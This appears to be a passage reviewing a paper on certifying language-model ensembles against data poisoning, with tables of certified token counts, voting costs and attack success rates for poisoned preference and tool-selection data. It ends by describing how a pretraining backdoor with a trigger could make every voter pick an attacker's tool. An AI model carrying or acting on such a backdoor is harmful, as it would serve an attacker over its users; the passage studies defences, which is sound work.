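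Without an attack, the vote gave the correct tool in 67% of calls, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

A single model answers in 0.3 seconds. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics card takes 150 seconds. Enough hardware to run them in parallel would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but the developer would have to pay to run 500 models on every request. Fine-tuning only the last three layers lets the models share most of the computation and makes the vote about six times faster, but it also lowers the accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

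Preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, was harder to certify. This experiment used 20 parts and three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of tokens the certificate covers, counted from the start of a reply. The stability figures use the run-off method described earlier.

| Model | Stable, 1 change | Stable, 5 changes | Stable, 9 changes | Valid, 1 change | Valid, 5 changes | Valid, 9 changes |
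|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

The paper's headline figure of eight stable tokens therefore holds against only one altered example. The guarantee falls to about one token against nine altered examples. Validity lasts longer, as expected of a weaker guarantee.

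Some of the stability comes from the models using stock phrases. When Ghitu and Wicker had the models vote on phrases, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones because many replies had become the same standard refusal.

They also report that, with nine changes, the share of prompts whose first token is certified rises from between 26% and 55% to more than 92% when an attacker must succeed on many prompts with the same poison. These figures need checking because the printed formula for this case lets the attacker influence only the models that already vote for the harmful token, while the accompanying proof assumes the reverse. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed formula, they would greatly underestimate the attacker.

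Voting did better against a real attack than its certificate guaranteed. The attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than nine examples. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on one of the single models and 5.7% of the time with 20 voters. Part of this improvement may come from shorter training, since each voter trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

All these certificates cover the post-training data and assume nothing about how the pretrained model was trained. The 500 voters in the tool experiment agree so often partly because they are nearly identical copies of that model. If a few hundred documents had planted a backdoor during pretraining and it survived fine-tuning, every voter would have it. When the trigger appeared, they could all vote for the attacker's tool, and the certified radius for that call would then be as large as the method allows.
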